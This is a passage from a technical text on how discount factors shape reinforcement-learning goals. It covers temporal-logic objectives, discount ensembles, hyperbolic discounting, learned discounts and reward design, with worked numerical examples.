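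Xuan and Wang leave open whether the result extends to value iteration and Q-learning, which change the policy as they run. Changing the policy can turn a group of states into a dead end after the algorithm has given them positive values.

Voloshin and colleagues also leave the steps between successes undiscounted and call their method eventual discounting. The agent gets a reward of 1 at each accepting state, and the discount is γ there and 1 elsewhere. Apart from the scale of the reward, this is the two-discount method with its larger discount set to 1. In their example, route a is worth 1/(1 − γ) and route b is worth 0.99/(1 − γ), so the agent makes the right choice for every γ between 0 and 1, which is the widest possible discount window.

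Other tasks have narrower windows, because runs that succeed many times before failing still earn a lot of reward. Voloshin and colleagues prove that the agent's probability of satisfying the formula falls short of the best possible by at most

2 log(1/γ) · O,

where log is the natural logarithm and O is the largest expected number of visits to accepting states, over all policies, on runs that eventually fail. If O is 10, the shortfall is at most 0.20 at γ = 0.99 and 0.02 at γ = 0.999. In a finite task O is finite, but the designer usually doesn't know it. With infinitely many possible policies, O can be infinite, and the bound then guarantees nothing. The method thus removes the need to know how long each round takes, but a safe γ still depends on how many rounds a doomed policy might complete.

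Voloshin and colleagues also trained agents in several simulated environments, including a small Pac-Man game and a driving task. They judged the results mostly by looking at the agents' paths, because calculating the probability of satisfying a formula in continuous environments is an open problem. The agents often completed the task, but these tests don't show how close the policies came to the highest possible probability of satisfying the formula.

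Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, object that eventual discounting ignores delay. For a goal such as "eventually reach the depot", a policy that takes ten steps has the same return as one that takes a million. They therefore return to discounting every step and accept that the agent may give up some probability of success for speed, though they expect the probability of success to remain high in general. The two routes show how this trade could go wrong, but a designer who cares about the number of completed rounds might reasonably prefer route b. The formula requires only endless repetition, so a designer who also wants speed has to specify that separately.

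### A discount for each part of the formula

Littman and colleagues' geometric LTL (GLTL) builds the discount into the logic by making each time operator expire with a fixed probability at every step. "Always safe" then means "safe until the operator expires", and "eventually at the depot" means "at the depot before the operator expires". Different operators in a formula can have different expiry rates. A program translates the formula into a small MDP that ends in success or failure, and combines this MDP with the environment.

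Discounted LTL, which Alur and colleagues study for reinforcement learning, instead scores each run between 0 and 1 and gives each temporal operator its own discount factor λ. "Eventually p" scores λⁿ if p first becomes true at step n, and "always p" scores 1 − λⁿ if p first fails at step n. "Not" subtracts a score from 1, "or" takes the larger of two scores, and "and" takes the smaller. The agent maximises the expected score.

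Both languages address the fragility of plain LTL. Suppose a robot should always stay in a safe area, and one action keeps it there with certainty while another fails with probability δ at each step. Under plain LTL, the second action satisfies the formula with probability 0 for any δ above 0, because the robot will fail sooner or later. No fixed number of trials can reliably tell a δ of zero from a sufficiently small positive one. With an expiry rate of e, the probability of success is

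e/(e + (1 − e)δ).

The expected score in discounted LTL is the same, with e = 1 − λ.

| Failure rate δ per step | Plain "always" | e = 0.01 | e = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.000001 | 0 | 0.9999 | 0.990 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0.990 | 0.500 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.010 |

At e = 0.01, mistaking a failure rate of 0.0001 for zero changes the result by only 0.01. Alur and colleagues prove that for discounted LTL, some learning algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy with high probability, and that the number of times it proposes a worse one has a limit independent of the transition probabilities. No such algorithm exists for plain LTL unless the designer supplies more information, such as the smallest nonzero transition probability.

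Eventual discounting keeps some of the fragility. If a robot waits outside a door that opens with probability one in a billion at each step, getting inside eventually counts as certain, but if the door never opens, it counts as impossible. Discounting for the time the robot takes to get inside would make both cases worth almost nothing.

This robustness covers errors in the transition probabilities, but not a designer's choice of the wrong discount. Suppose a robot must reach the depot by either a safe route of 100 steps or a route of 10 steps that fails half the time. Plain LTL favours the safe route. In GLTL with an expiry rate of 0.01, the robot reaches the depot in time with probability 0.37 by the safe route and 0.45 by the risky one, so it takes the risky route. It takes the safe route only if the expiry rate is below about 0.0077. Lowering the rate fixes this choice but makes the agent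 more sensitive to errors in the transition probabilities, as the last column of the table shows.

When two parts of a goal conflict in discounted LTL, the agent's behaviour can depend directly on λ. Alur and colleagues consider "always p and eventually not p", which no run can satisfy. An agent that keeps p true for k steps scores the smaller of λᵏ and 1 − λᵏ, so it should stop keeping p true when λᵏ is close to one half. This takes 7 steps at λ = 0.9, 69 steps at λ = 0.99 and 693 steps at λ = 0.999.

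With several discounts, the right value for one can depend on the others. Alur and colleagues give the formula "eventually always p", with discount λ₁ for "eventually" and λ₂ for "always". A stretch of m steps with p true, starting at step n, scores λ₁ⁿ(1 − λ₂ᵐ), and a run's score is that of its best stretch. Suppose the agent can have p for 10 steps now or for 100 steps starting at step 20. If λ₂ is 0.99, it should wait when λ₁ is above 0.910. If λ₂ is 0.9, it should wait only when λ₁ is above 0.979. At λ₁ = 0.95, the agent should therefore wait if λ₂ is 0.99 but take the 10 steps now if λ₂ is 0.9.

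Separate discounts also make the best policy harder to compute. Alur and colleagues show that when all operators share one discount, an optimal policy needs only finite memory, and an automaton can issue rewards whose ordinary discounted return equals the formula's score. When the discounts differ, the best policy may need infinite memory, and computing it was still an open problem in 2023, even for a fully known environment.

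## Learning for many discount factors at once

An agent can learn the best behaviour for many discount factors from the same experience. Q-learning updates the value of an action from the reward and the next state, and the update works regardless of why the agent took the action. A program can therefore keep a separate table of values for each discount factor and update all of them after every step. Some algorithms combine these tables to discount in a new way, which changes the goal. Others keep the original goal and use the tables to learn better or to have several policies ready.

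### A set of policies to choose from

Reinke (2020), in *Time Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of going out for lunch. On a quiet day a person walks to the best restaurant, and on a busy day to the best one they can reach in time. Reinke's independent γ-ensemble prepares an agent for such changes:

1. For each discount factor, the agent learns a table of action values. Taking the highest-valued action in every state gives one policy per discount factor.
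2. For each policy, the agent also learns the expected total reward R, without discounting, and the expected number of steps T until the task ends. It updates these two estimates only after actions that the policy would have chosen itself.
3. At the start of an episode, the agent receives an objective f(R, T), such as "R if T is at most 5, otherwise −10". It picks the policy with the highest f and follows it to the end.

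The goal here is f, and the discount factors only supply candidate policies. Reinke tested an ensemble of 45 discount factors on a grid with seven exits, where more distant exits brought larger rewards and one move in ten went in a random direction. The objective changed every 6,000 episodes, for nine objectives in all. The ensemble learned its policies in under 1,000 episodes and then adapted to each new objective immediately. An ordinary Q-learning agent, which also kept track of the time step, had to start again for each objective and took about 3,000 episodes. Its final performance was worse than the ensemble's on five objectives and about equal on three.

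On the remaining objective, a limit of five steps, ordinary Q-learning did slightly better. No discount factor leads to the best exit for that limit. The parcel robot would have the same problem if it could also choose a medium parcel with a reward of 1.3 at step 7. With a deadline of ten steps, the medium parcel is the best choice, because the large parcel arrives too late and the small one is worth less. But at the γ where the small and large parcels tie, γ⁵ is about 0.71, so the medium parcel is worth only 1.3 × 0.71 = 0.92 times as much as either. At a lower γ it falls further behind the small parcel, and at a higher γ further behind the large one. It would need a reward above 1.41 to be the best choice at even one γ, so adding more discount factors to the ensemble doesn't help.

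The ensemble also fails on positive circuits. In one of Reinke's examples, the agent receives a reward of 2 for each step it stays put and at most 1 in total for leaving, so no policy in the ensemble ever finishes. A third weakness is that the agent applies f to averages. If a route takes three steps half the time and seven steps otherwise, its average of five steps meets the limit, but the agent is late half the time.

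Reinke's alternative, the n-step ensemble, replaces the discount factors with step counts. Its nth table holds the best total reward over the next n steps. If any actions can finish the task within those steps, the table considers only those actions. After each step, the agent moves to the table for n − 1. The n-step ensemble learns every best trade-off between expected reward and time, including the exit that the γ-ensemble missed, but it needs a table for each number of steps.

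### Hyperbolic discounting as a mixture

Q-learning cannot directly estimate values under hyperbolic discounting, with its weights of 1/(1 + kt), because it links the value of one state to the next by a constant factor. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, construct them from ordinary discounted values. Take k = 1 and average γᵗ over all discount factors from 0 to 1. Since the integral of γᵗ is γᵗ⁺¹/(t + 1),

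∫₀¹ γᵗ dγ = 1/(1 + t).

A return is a sum of discounted rewards, so averaging discount functions also averages the returns. Hyperbolic discounting multiplies a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + kt). For any fixed policy, the hyperbolic value of an action is an average of its values under all discount factors γ between 0 and 1. When k = 1, every γ has equal weight. For other positive values of k, each γ has a weight of (1/k) · γ^(1/k − 1).

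This average has a natural interpretation if γ is the probability that the task continues after each step. Suppose this probability differs between episodes, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and the agent cannot observe it. The chance that the task is still running after t steps is then 1/(1 + t). The chance of surviving the next step rises from 1/2 at the start to 10/11 after nine steps, because an agent that has lasted nine steps is probably in one of the safer episodes. Peter Sozou had published the general result in 1998 that if the risk λ, defined by γ = e^(−λ), follows an exponential distribution with mean k, the chance of surviving t steps is 1/(1 + kt).

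Hyperbolic discounting can therefore be part of the goal or reflect a belief about the environment. A designer who wants to maximize total reward but doesn't know how dangerous the environment is can use it even if they value later rewards as much as earlier ones.

A program can only learn finitely many values, so Fedus and colleagues choose a set of discount factors, with more of them near 1, and replace the integral with a sum:

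Σ (γᵢ₊₁ − γᵢ) · w(γᵢ) · Q(s, a; γᵢ),

where w is the weight given above and Q(s, a; γᵢ) is the value learned with γᵢ. They cap the largest γ to keep learning stable, and the cap removes part of the long tail that makes hyperbolic discounting distinctive. With k = 1 and a cap of 0.99, even an exact integral up to the cap gives a reward 100 steps away only 36% of its intended weight.

The formula also differs from ordinary Q-learning because it averages the values of one policy, whereas Q-learning estimates the value of the best policy for each γ. In the earlier choice between a reward of 1 now and 1.3 one step later, with γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.95 weighted equally, the best values are 1 and 1.235, which average 1.12. But the agent has to choose one option, and neither is worth more than 1 on average.

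### Tests with hidden risks and Atari games

Fedus and colleagues tested the approximation in Pathworld, a small environment where the agent chooses one path. Path i takes i² steps and ends with a reward of i. The agent trains with hyperbolic discounting and no risk of death. In the test, rewards are undiscounted and the agent may die at any step, with a risk λ that changes between episodes and averages 0.05. The expected reward of path i is therefore i/(1 + 0.05i²), which is highest for paths 4 and 5, at 2.22. If a designer treated the average risk as certain and set γ to e^(−0.05) ≈ 0.951, the agent would choose path 3, which has an expected reward of 2.07. Uncertainty about the risk justifies more patience, because most of the expected reward from long paths comes from the safest episodes.

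The mixture estimated the values of the paths with a mean squared error of 0.002, while single discount factors gave errors from 0.566 to 2.809. Much of this advantage depends on knowing the distribution of risks. When the agent assumed a k of 0.1 instead of 0.05, the error rose to 0.493, and at 0.025 it was 0.814, worse than the best single γ. When the true risks followed a uniform distribution with the same mean, the hyperbolic agent's error was 0.235, compared with 0.266 for γ = 0.975. A low error also matters less when the agent only has to choose once. With γ = 0.975, it picks one of the best paths even though it misjudges their values.

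The researchers then modified Rainbow, at the time a strong agent for Atari games. Their network had a shared part that processed the screen and a small separate output for each discount factor. An agent that acted on the hyperbolic mixture beat Rainbow in 14 of 19 games, with three training runs per game. To find out why, they trained another agent that had the same outputs but chose its actions using a single fixed γ, and it did almost as well.

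Most of the improvement therefore came from learning the extra predictions, which researchers call auxiliary tasks, rather than from acting on a different goal. Predicting rewards over both short and long horizons requires the shared part of the network to represent more about the game, and the output that chooses the actions can use this extra information too. Atari games have no hidden risk that varies between episodes, so there was little reason to expect hyperbolic discounting itself to help.

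The auxiliary task also improved an older agent, C51, in nine of ten games. But it worked poorly with prioritised replay, which retrains more often on experiences the agent predicted badly. The combination hurt performance in four of ten games, perhaps because the program averaged the prediction errors over all discount factors. In preliminary tests, using only the errors for the largest γ worked better.

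### Time, risk and the need for a clock

The Atari agent that acts on the mixture gives the discount factors the same weights at every step, as if each moment were the start of the episode. An agent that takes its own survival into account should multiply the weight of each γ by γ after every step, which is the rule that makes a weighted sum time consistent. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) similarly criticizes Fedus and colleagues' policy for ignoring that, with hyperbolic discounting, the best action generally depends on how much time has passed. It reports that a time-dependent version learned faster in a simple environment and did better on Atari games.

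Their method also covers attitudes to risk. In one example, an agent on a grid chooses among six targets that take 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12 moves to reach. One target gives a reward of 20 for certain, and each of the others gives one of two rewards with equal probability. The table shows the best target for three levels of risk aversion.

| Attitude to risk | With γ = 0.8 | With hyperbolic discounting, k = 1 |
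|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 70 or 0, after 4 moves | 40 or 0, after 2 moves |
| Averse | 40 or 10, after 6 moves | 70 or 20, after 10 moves |
| More averse | 20 for certain, after 8 moves | 40 or 30, after 12 moves |

Replacing γ = 0.8 with hyperbolic discounting makes the risk-neutral agent choose an earlier target and the risk-averse agents choose later ones. It penalises the first steps of delay more and later steps less, so its effect depends on which targets an agent is comparing. Discounting also shrinks the spread of a gamble, which makes a distant gamble look safer under the measure of risk in this example.

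To plan with such preferences, Moghimi and colleagues add two numbers to the state: the time step and a "stock", which is the discounted reward collected so far divided by the current discount weight. The total outcome as judged from the start equals the current weight times the sum of the stock and the return still to come, so the agent can evaluate later decisions by its original preferences. For tasks with a known last step, they prove that working backwards from the end gives an optimal policy for a broad class of risk measures. The designer has to supply the discount function, as part of the goal, and the attitude to risk.

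### Several timescales for one goal

*Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Dutenhefner, Shehmar and colleagues, 2026) uses several horizons only to help learning. Its agents learn from recorded data to reach any state a person names. The reward is −1 per step until the agent arrives. In a deterministic environment, the shortest route is then best at every discount factor, so γ hardly matters for the goal, but it matters a lot for learning.

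Suppose the goal is d steps away and the agent considers an intermediate target that is Δ steps closer to it. The target's value exceeds that of the current state by

γ^(d − Δ) · (1 − γ^Δ)/(1 − γ).

For distant goals this difference becomes too small for a network to learn. One remedy is to treat k steps as a single step, which replaces d and Δ in the formula with d/k and Δ/k. At γ = 0.99 and Δ = 25, the differences are:

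| Steps treated as one, k | Goal 50 steps away | Goal 1,000 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3 | 0.0012 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

With k = 1, the agent has to detect a difference of about a thousandth between values near −100. With k = 100, it can barely distinguish targets close to the goal. The best k for small steps is roughly −d · log γ, so it grows with the distance d.

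Dutenhefner and colleagues train one network to learn the values for many k, with k as an input. They then train a single policy to imitate recorded moves. Each move's weight grows exponentially with its advantage and is averaged over several k. Timescales at which the moves do not clearly differ have little influence, so nobody has to choose the right k for each goal.

On OGBench, a collection of simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, the new method's average success rate was 25 percentage points higher than that of HIQL, a similar method that learns values only at k = 1, and 7 points higher than that of OTA, which uses one k tuned for each environment. In one of the largest ant mazes, where the data contained only short stretches of the necessary routes, HIQL succeeded 2% of the time, OTA 29% and the new method 38%. OTA did better in one humanoid maze, where it succeeded 82% of the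 time and the new method 73%. On manipulation tasks where the agent received exact positions instead of images, a simpler method that doesn't use intermediate targets did much better than all three. When the researchers removed k from the network's input but still trained it on many timescales, success in a giant point maze dropped from 82% to 40%.

### Letting the agent learn its discount factor

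If different tasks need different values of γ, an engineer may want the agent to find the right value itself. The agent needs a signal other than its own discounted return to do this. If the parcel robot chose γ to maximise that return, it would set γ as close to 1 as possible and idle, because this gives the largest return. In a task with a reward of −1 per step, an agent would choose γ = 0, because its return would then be only −1 even if it failed forever.

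*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* uses the undiscounted total reward. In its experiments, the best horizon differed between tasks. When an agent had to collect 40 rewards scattered over a grid, horizons of 16 to 32 steps worked best, and longer ones were better when the rewards were sparse or spread out. In a task with one distant goal, horizons of 32 to 512 steps worked well. In a task with four rooms and a large reward that disappeared after a time limit, the best horizon was 128 steps.

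The method keeps one table for each discount factor, and a small network decides how much weight each table gets in each state. The agent acts on the weighted average Q. Every 50 steps, the program adjusts the weights to reduce the square of

r + Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

averaged over the possible next actions a′. This is the usual prediction error with γ = 1, so the signal assumes that the designer wants the undiscounted total. The discount factors are there only to help the agent learn.

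In ten runs through the three tasks in sequence, the agent always learned to collect the large reward in the last task, but it often missed some of the small ones. In five of the runs, most of the weight in that task went to discount factors that had performed worse on their own. The paper proves that the signal finds the best horizon, but the proof assumes that the table with the best horizon also has the smallest error. This assumption is doubtful, because if a table has learned its values exactly, its error under this signal is (1 − γ) times the expected value of the next state. The table for γ = 1 would then have no error, and the signal would always favour it. When the program gives more weight to a lower γ, it does so because the tables are still inaccurate. The weights show which table is currently most consistent with the undiscounted total, and that table may not lead to the best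 behaviour.

In *AdaGamma*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) use a network to choose a discount factor γ(s) between 0.9 and 0.999 for each state. They show that a network trained only to reduce the square of the prediction error r + γ(s)V(s′) − V(s) can do so without learning anything about the task, because a lower γ(s) makes the target depend less on the uncertain estimate V(s′). In a simulated navigation task, the discount factors chosen this way collapsed to almost the same number in every state, with a mean of 0.911 and a standard deviation of 0.0014. Without extra penalties to keep them away from the limits, they all went to the minimum of 0.9.

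AdaGamma instead compares r + γ(s)V(s′) with a separate estimate that uses a reference discount factor to sum the next five rewards and the value of the state after them. The network cannot change this estimate directly, so lowering γ(s) no longer guarantees a smaller error. The standard deviation of γ(s) across states rose to about 0.022 and stayed there when the researchers removed the penalties.

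The method was combined with SAC, a common algorithm for controlling robots, and tested against fixed discount factors in five runs each. On a simulated humanoid it scored 6,908, compared with 5,371 at the usual γ = 0.99 and 6,346 at 0.98, the best fixed value tested. Lowering the fixed γ to 0.98 therefore achieved much of the gain over the default. On a simulated ant the method scored 4,130, compared with 3,779 for the best fixed value, but the scores varied by more than 1,000 between runs.

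Wang and colleagues intend γ(s) as a learning discount, not as part of the goal. The learned values are not a property of the task, because they can depend on the algorithm. On the ant, the average γ was 0.973 with SAC but 0.999 with PPO, another standard algorithm. These correspond to horizons of 37 and 1,000 steps for the same robot and rewards, although the two algorithms agreed closely on three other tasks. If the value estimates were exact for the reference discount, the best γ(s) would equal the reference in every state, so differences between states largely reflect errors in the estimates. In the main SAC version, the reference itself slowly follows the average of the learned values. The method does not measure how much the designer cares about later rewards.

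The designer expresses a goal through the reward and through the score that decides whether to keep the trained agent. Wang and colleagues also ran a four-week trial on the platform of JD Logistics, a Chinese delivery company, in which agents chose coupons for about a million users. The agent with AdaGamma produced more orders per user than standard SAC at almost the same coupon cost. This is good evidence that the method served the company's goal, but little evidence about whether the learned horizons suited the users, whose interests counted only to the extent that they led to orders.

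A learned discount can still change the agent's behavior in ways that such a score may miss. Suppose a robot has to pass through ten states, and the network lowers γ(s) there from 0.99 to 0.9 because the robot's value estimates in those states are unreliable. Rewards beyond the ten states then count for about 35% of their value instead of 90% when the robot decides whether to enter. If the robot can cause an accident after those states, the penalty for it loses most of its influence on that decision.

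## Whether a set of discount factors makes a goal more robust

A designer who is unsure which γ to use could give the agent several values and a rule for combining them. We can test whether this helps by measuring how far the values can move before the agent stops choosing the intended policy. With a single γ, the parcel robot fetches the large parcel for any value from 0.933 to 0.9885. A set of discount factors makes the goal more robust only if it tolerates larger errors than the single γ does.

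Economists have the same problem when they value long-term projects such as climate policy. In *On Multiple Discount Rates*, Chambers and Echenique cite a survey of more than 2,000 economists whose recommended rates averaged 3.96% a year, with a standard deviation of 2.94 percentage points. US government guidance allowed rates from 1% to 7% for effects on later generations. A benefit a century away keeps 37% of its value at a rate of 1% and 0.1% at a rate of 7%.

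### Seven rules for three discount factors

Suppose the designer gives the parcel robot the values 0.9, 0.97 and 0.995, of which only 0.97 lies in the window. The returns are:

| γ | Small parcel | Large parcel | Idling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.810 | 0.565 | 0.200 |
| 0.97 | 0.941 | 1.388 | 0.667 |
| 0.995 | 0.990 | 1.883 | 4.000 |

If all three values were in the window, the large parcel would have the highest return in every row and any sensible rule would choose it. But any one of the values would then also work alone, so a set can help only if some of its values are wrong. Here are seven rules applied to the returns above:

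| Rule | Small parcel | Large parcel | Idling | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum of returns | 2.741 | 3.836 | 4.867 | idle |
| Highest sum, each return times 1 − γ | 0.114 | 0.108 | 0.060 | small |
| Highest worst-case return | 0.810 | 0.565 | 0.200 | small |
| Highest worst case, each return times 1 − γ | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.020 | idle |
| Smallest worst-case regret | 3.010 | 2.117 | 0.721 | idle |
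| Highest worst-case share of the best return | 0.248 | 0.471 | 0.247 | large |
| Most pairwise majority votes won | 1 | 2 | 0 | large |

The plain sum favours idling because idling has more than twice the return of the large parcel at γ = 0.995, and this difference outweighs those in the other two rows. With 0.9 and 0.97 fixed, the robot fetches the large parcel only if the highest discount factor is below about 0.993.

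Multiplying each return by 1 − γ gives idling the same value, 0.02, in every row. It also shrinks the value of a single delivery at high γ, so the large parcel contributes 0.056 at γ = 0.9 but 0.009 at γ = 0.995. The row with the lowest γ therefore has the most influence on the result, and the small parcel ranks first.

The worst-case return has a similar bias. When no reward is negative, returns never fall as γ rises, so the worst case is always the lowest γ in the set. Chambers and Echenique multiply the return by 1 − γ in their version of this rule, so that a constant stream has the same value at every discount factor. The worst case for both deliveries is then γ = 0.995, and the robot idles.

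The published version of *On Multiple Discount Rates* (2018) also considers a rule that scores each stream by the lowest of several weighted averages. Suppose we apply this rule to the returns multiplied by 1 − γ and allow every weighting that gives each discount factor a weight of at least ε. The robot then idles if ε is below 0.134, fetches the large parcel if ε is between 0.134 and 0.223, and fetches the small one if ε is higher. A designer who adopts this rule because they are unsure of γ therefore has to choose ε.

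Regret is the difference between the best possible return and the return of the chosen policy. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) minimises the largest regret when costs and transition probabilities are uncertain, because maximising the worst-case return often makes policies overly cautious. When the discount factor is uncertain, however, regret depends on the scale of the returns. Fetching the large parcel has a regret of 2.117 at γ = 0.995, where all returns are high, while idling never has a regret above 0.721, so minimising the largest regret favours idling over fetching the large parcel.

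Dividing each return by the best one at the same γ removes this difference in scale. Fetching the large parcel, which is the right policy, then yields at least 47% of the best return at all three discount factors, while each other option falls to about 25% at one of them, so the rule seems to work. But Rigter and colleagues point out that hedging generally requires random choices. If the robot may choose at random, it can raise its guaranteed share to 62% by fetching the small parcel 43% of the time, fetching the large one only 10% of the time and otherwise idling.

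A majority vote compares the options in pairs, and the option with the higher return under most of the discount factors wins each pair. With 0.9, 0.97 and 0.995, the large parcel wins, because it beats the small one at 0.97 and 0.995 and beats idling at 0.9 and 0.97. With 0.97, 0.99 and 0.995, idling beats both parcels by two votes to one. Some sets produce no winner. With 0.1, 0.9 and 0.985, idling beats the small parcel, the small parcel beats the large one, and the large one beats idling. Jackson and Yariv prove that such cycles are a general problem for voting methods in which no single member dictates the result. Borissov, Pakhnin and Puppe (2017) likewise find that when voters differ only in their discount factors, usually no consumption plan wins a majority against every alternative.

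A designer could instead accept only comparisons on which all the discount factors agree. For example, a reward of 1 now, a loss of 2 one step later and a reward of 1 the step after that total 1 − 2γ + γ² = (1 − γ)². This is positive for every γ below 1, so all such discount factors favour accepting the sequence. *The Pareto Comparisons of a Group of Exponential Discounters* (Chambers and Echenique, 2020) characterises the comparisons that every discount factor in a given interval supports. Requiring agreement can rule out options that are worse at every γ, but 0.9, 0.97 and 0.995 do not agree on any pair of options in the parcel task.

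### One wrong value and a shared error

Only the worst-case share and the majority vote chose the large parcel. The next table shows how much each discount factor can change, with the other two fixed, before the robot chooses something else. It excludes random choices.

| Value that moves | Worst-case share | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.811 to 0.969 | 0.770 to 0.9885 |
| 0.97 | 0.811 to 0.997 | 0.933 to 0.9885 |
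| 0.995 | 0.897 to 0.997 | 0.933 to 1 |

Most of these ranges are wider than the original window, so both rules can tolerate a large error in one value. Under the worst-case share, however, the robot starts to idle if the designer corrects 0.9 to 0.97, even though two of the three values are then right. The 0.9 was too low, but it gave idling a poor worst case, which offset the error in 0.995.

Designers may also misjudge the time scale of the whole task and set every discount factor wrong in the same direction. The effective horizons in the set are 10, 33 and 200 steps. If we multiply all three by the same factor, the worst-case share rule selects the large parcel only while the middle horizon is between 22 and 48 steps. A single discount factor selects it when its horizon is between 15 and 87 steps, so the worst-case share rule is less robust to a shared error.

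The majority vote also works from 15 to 87 steps. As long as all the discount factors are above 0.770, each pair of options ties at only one discount factor in the relevant range. The majority therefore always agrees with the median discount factor, and the robot does exactly what it would do with the median alone.

This helps when the errors are independent. Suppose a designer's guess at the effective horizon is uniformly distributed on a logarithmic scale between 5 and 500 steps. One guess falls in the window 38% of the time, while the median of three independent guesses does so 53% of the time. But the designer could take the median and give the agent a single γ. The gain comes from having more guesses, and it disappears if they all rest on the same misunderstanding.

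### A separate discount for each reward

The designer could also assign a different discount factor to each reward. Suppose the reward for idling always has γ = 0.9, so idling forever is worth 0.2, and deliveries have their own discount factor. The large parcel now beats idling when the delivery discount factor is above 0.825, and beats the small parcel when it is above 0.933. The window therefore has the same lower edge as before and no upper edge.

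The robot chooses the large parcel for any delivery discount above 0.933 and any idling discount below 0.977. The designer can therefore get both values slightly wrong, whereas a single shared value has to be high enough for deliveries and low enough for idling. Separate discounts had a similar advantage for goals in linear temporal logic, where leaving the steps between successes undiscounted removed the bias towards frequent rewards.

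However, this result assumes that the robot chooses only once. Suppose it can leave the dock at any later step, and deliveries have a discount factor of 0.99. The large parcel is worth 1.773, so leaving one step later reduces this value by 0.01 × 1.773 = 0.0177, while one more step on the dock adds 0.02 in reward. The best plan is to idle for two steps and then go. If the robot replans at every step with the original weights, it will always choose to wait a little longer and will never leave.

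In general, waiting one more step is worthwhile when

0.02 > (1 − γ) · 2γ¹²,

where γ is the delivery discount. This is the condition for idling to beat the large parcel under a single discount factor, so the upper edge is back at exactly 0.9885. To avoid this, the robot has to keep track of time, as Pitis proposed for weighted sums in general. It then sets out after two idle steps with a delivery discount of 0.99 and after 23 with 0.999.

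A simpler remedy is to keep one discount factor and cut the idle reward from 0.02 to 0.002. The upper edge then moves to about 0.999, or an effective horizon of almost 1,000 steps, and the robot needs no clock. Both remedies require the designer to know that the idle reward is the problem, and changing the reward is then usually easier than adding a discount factor.

### Rewards with a wide window

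Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, measure part of the discount window directly. Given a target policy and a task with discount factor γ, they define the subjective discount of a reward function as the smallest γ̃ such that the target policy is optimal for every discount factor from γ̃ to γ. For the parcel robot with γ = 0.95, the subjective discount is 0.933. Tessler and Mannor's critical discount is similar, but it is the smallest value that gives the right policy, even if some higher values do not.

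The algorithm uses linear programming to find rewards between −1 and 1 that maximize δ, the smallest margin by which the target action is better than any alternative at both γ and a chosen lower discount factor. The test environment was a small grid with a goal and a lava cell, where each move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time. Out of about 10 million random reward functions, only 5,000 led to the target policy, and the lowest subjective discounts among these were around 0.55. The algorithm found a reward function with a subjective discount of almost zero. Agents trained with it preferred the target action on 88,364 of their first 100,000 steps, compared with 83,666 for the original rewards.

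They also used a chain of 60 states with a goal at the far end and γ = 0.95. The best action counted as distinguishable only if it led by at least 0.01.

| Reward | Subjective discount | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at the goal | undefined, lead too small | |
| −1 per step | 0.925 | 13 steps |
| −1 per step and 1 at the goal | 0.924 | 13 steps |
| The same, with equal rewards at subgoals | 0.951 | 20 steps |
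| The same, with rising rewards at subgoals | 0.823 | 6 steps |
| A separate reward for every state | 0.213 | 1 step |

The equal subgoal rewards leave no room for error, because their subjective discount is slightly above the task's 0.95. The agent also learned more slowly with them than with no subgoal rewards. The rising rewards worked much better. Still, a wider window does not always speed up learning, and in the grid an intermediate subjective discount gave the best results.

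Sowerby and colleagues wanted to speed up learning, not to protect against a wrong γ. Their measure covers only values below the task's own discount factor, so at γ = 0.95 it would not detect that the parcel robot starts to idle above 0.9885. The linear programme also checks only the two ends of the range. A policy can be optimal at both ends but not in between, so a designer who wants a wide window also has to check the values between them.

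Widening the window can change what the robot does in other situations. If the designer raises the reward for the large parcel from 2 to 10, the lower edge drops from 0.933 to 0.794, but at γ = 0.97 the robot will then wait up to 75 extra steps for a large parcel rather than up to 22. If the designer wants it to wait 22 steps but not 23, a ratio of 2 requires a γ between 0.969 and 0.970. Any other ratio requires a different γ, set just as precisely. A wide range of discount factors can work for a goal only if the designer does not need such an exact trade-off between reward and delay.

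Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, avoid exact trade-offs by asking for less. In their tasks, reaching a goal or an obstacle ends the attempt. One policy dominates another if, by every deadline, it is at least as likely to have reached a goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, with a strict advantage somewhere. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it. It is not enough to give goals more reward than ordinary states and obstacles less. When they drew 1,000 such reward functions at random for a small grid, 90.5% led to dominated policies. They prove that the optimal policy is Pareto-optimal in any environment of this kind if

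obstacle reward < (ordinary reward)/(1 − γ) < goal reward.

The middle term is the return from wandering through ordinary states forever. It depends on γ, but a designer can often choose rewards that satisfy the condition for many values of γ at once. With rewards of −1 for an obstacle, −0.04 for an ordinary state and 1 for a goal, the condition holds for every γ below 0.96. If the reward for ordinary states is 0 instead, it holds for every γ below 1. Meeting the condition keeps the agent from clearly bad policies, but γ still determines which Pareto-optimal policy it follows. In the earlier choice between a safe route of 100 steps and one of 10 steps that fails half the time, both routes are Pareto-optimal. With a reward only at the goal, the robot takes the safe route only if γ is above 0.992.

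### A walking speed that does not depend on γ

In some tasks, the designer can write a reward that makes the same behaviour optimal at every discount factor. Kwiatkowski, Pettré and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning*, wanted simulated pedestrians to walk to their goals with as little energy as possible. They estimate that a person walking at v metres per second uses

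e_s + e_w v²

units of energy per second for each kilogram of body weight, where e_s = 2.23 and e_w = 1.26. On a straight path, the most efficient speed is √(e_s/e_w), or about 1.33 metres per second.

If the reward is simply minus the energy used, discounting can make standing still the best choice. Walking at the efficient speed uses twice as much energy per second as standing. The agent uses the extra energy now, but arriving saves energy only later. With γ = 0.99 and steps of a tenth of a second, walking at that speed is better than standing still forever only if the trip takes less than 6.9 seconds, enough time to cover about 9 metres.

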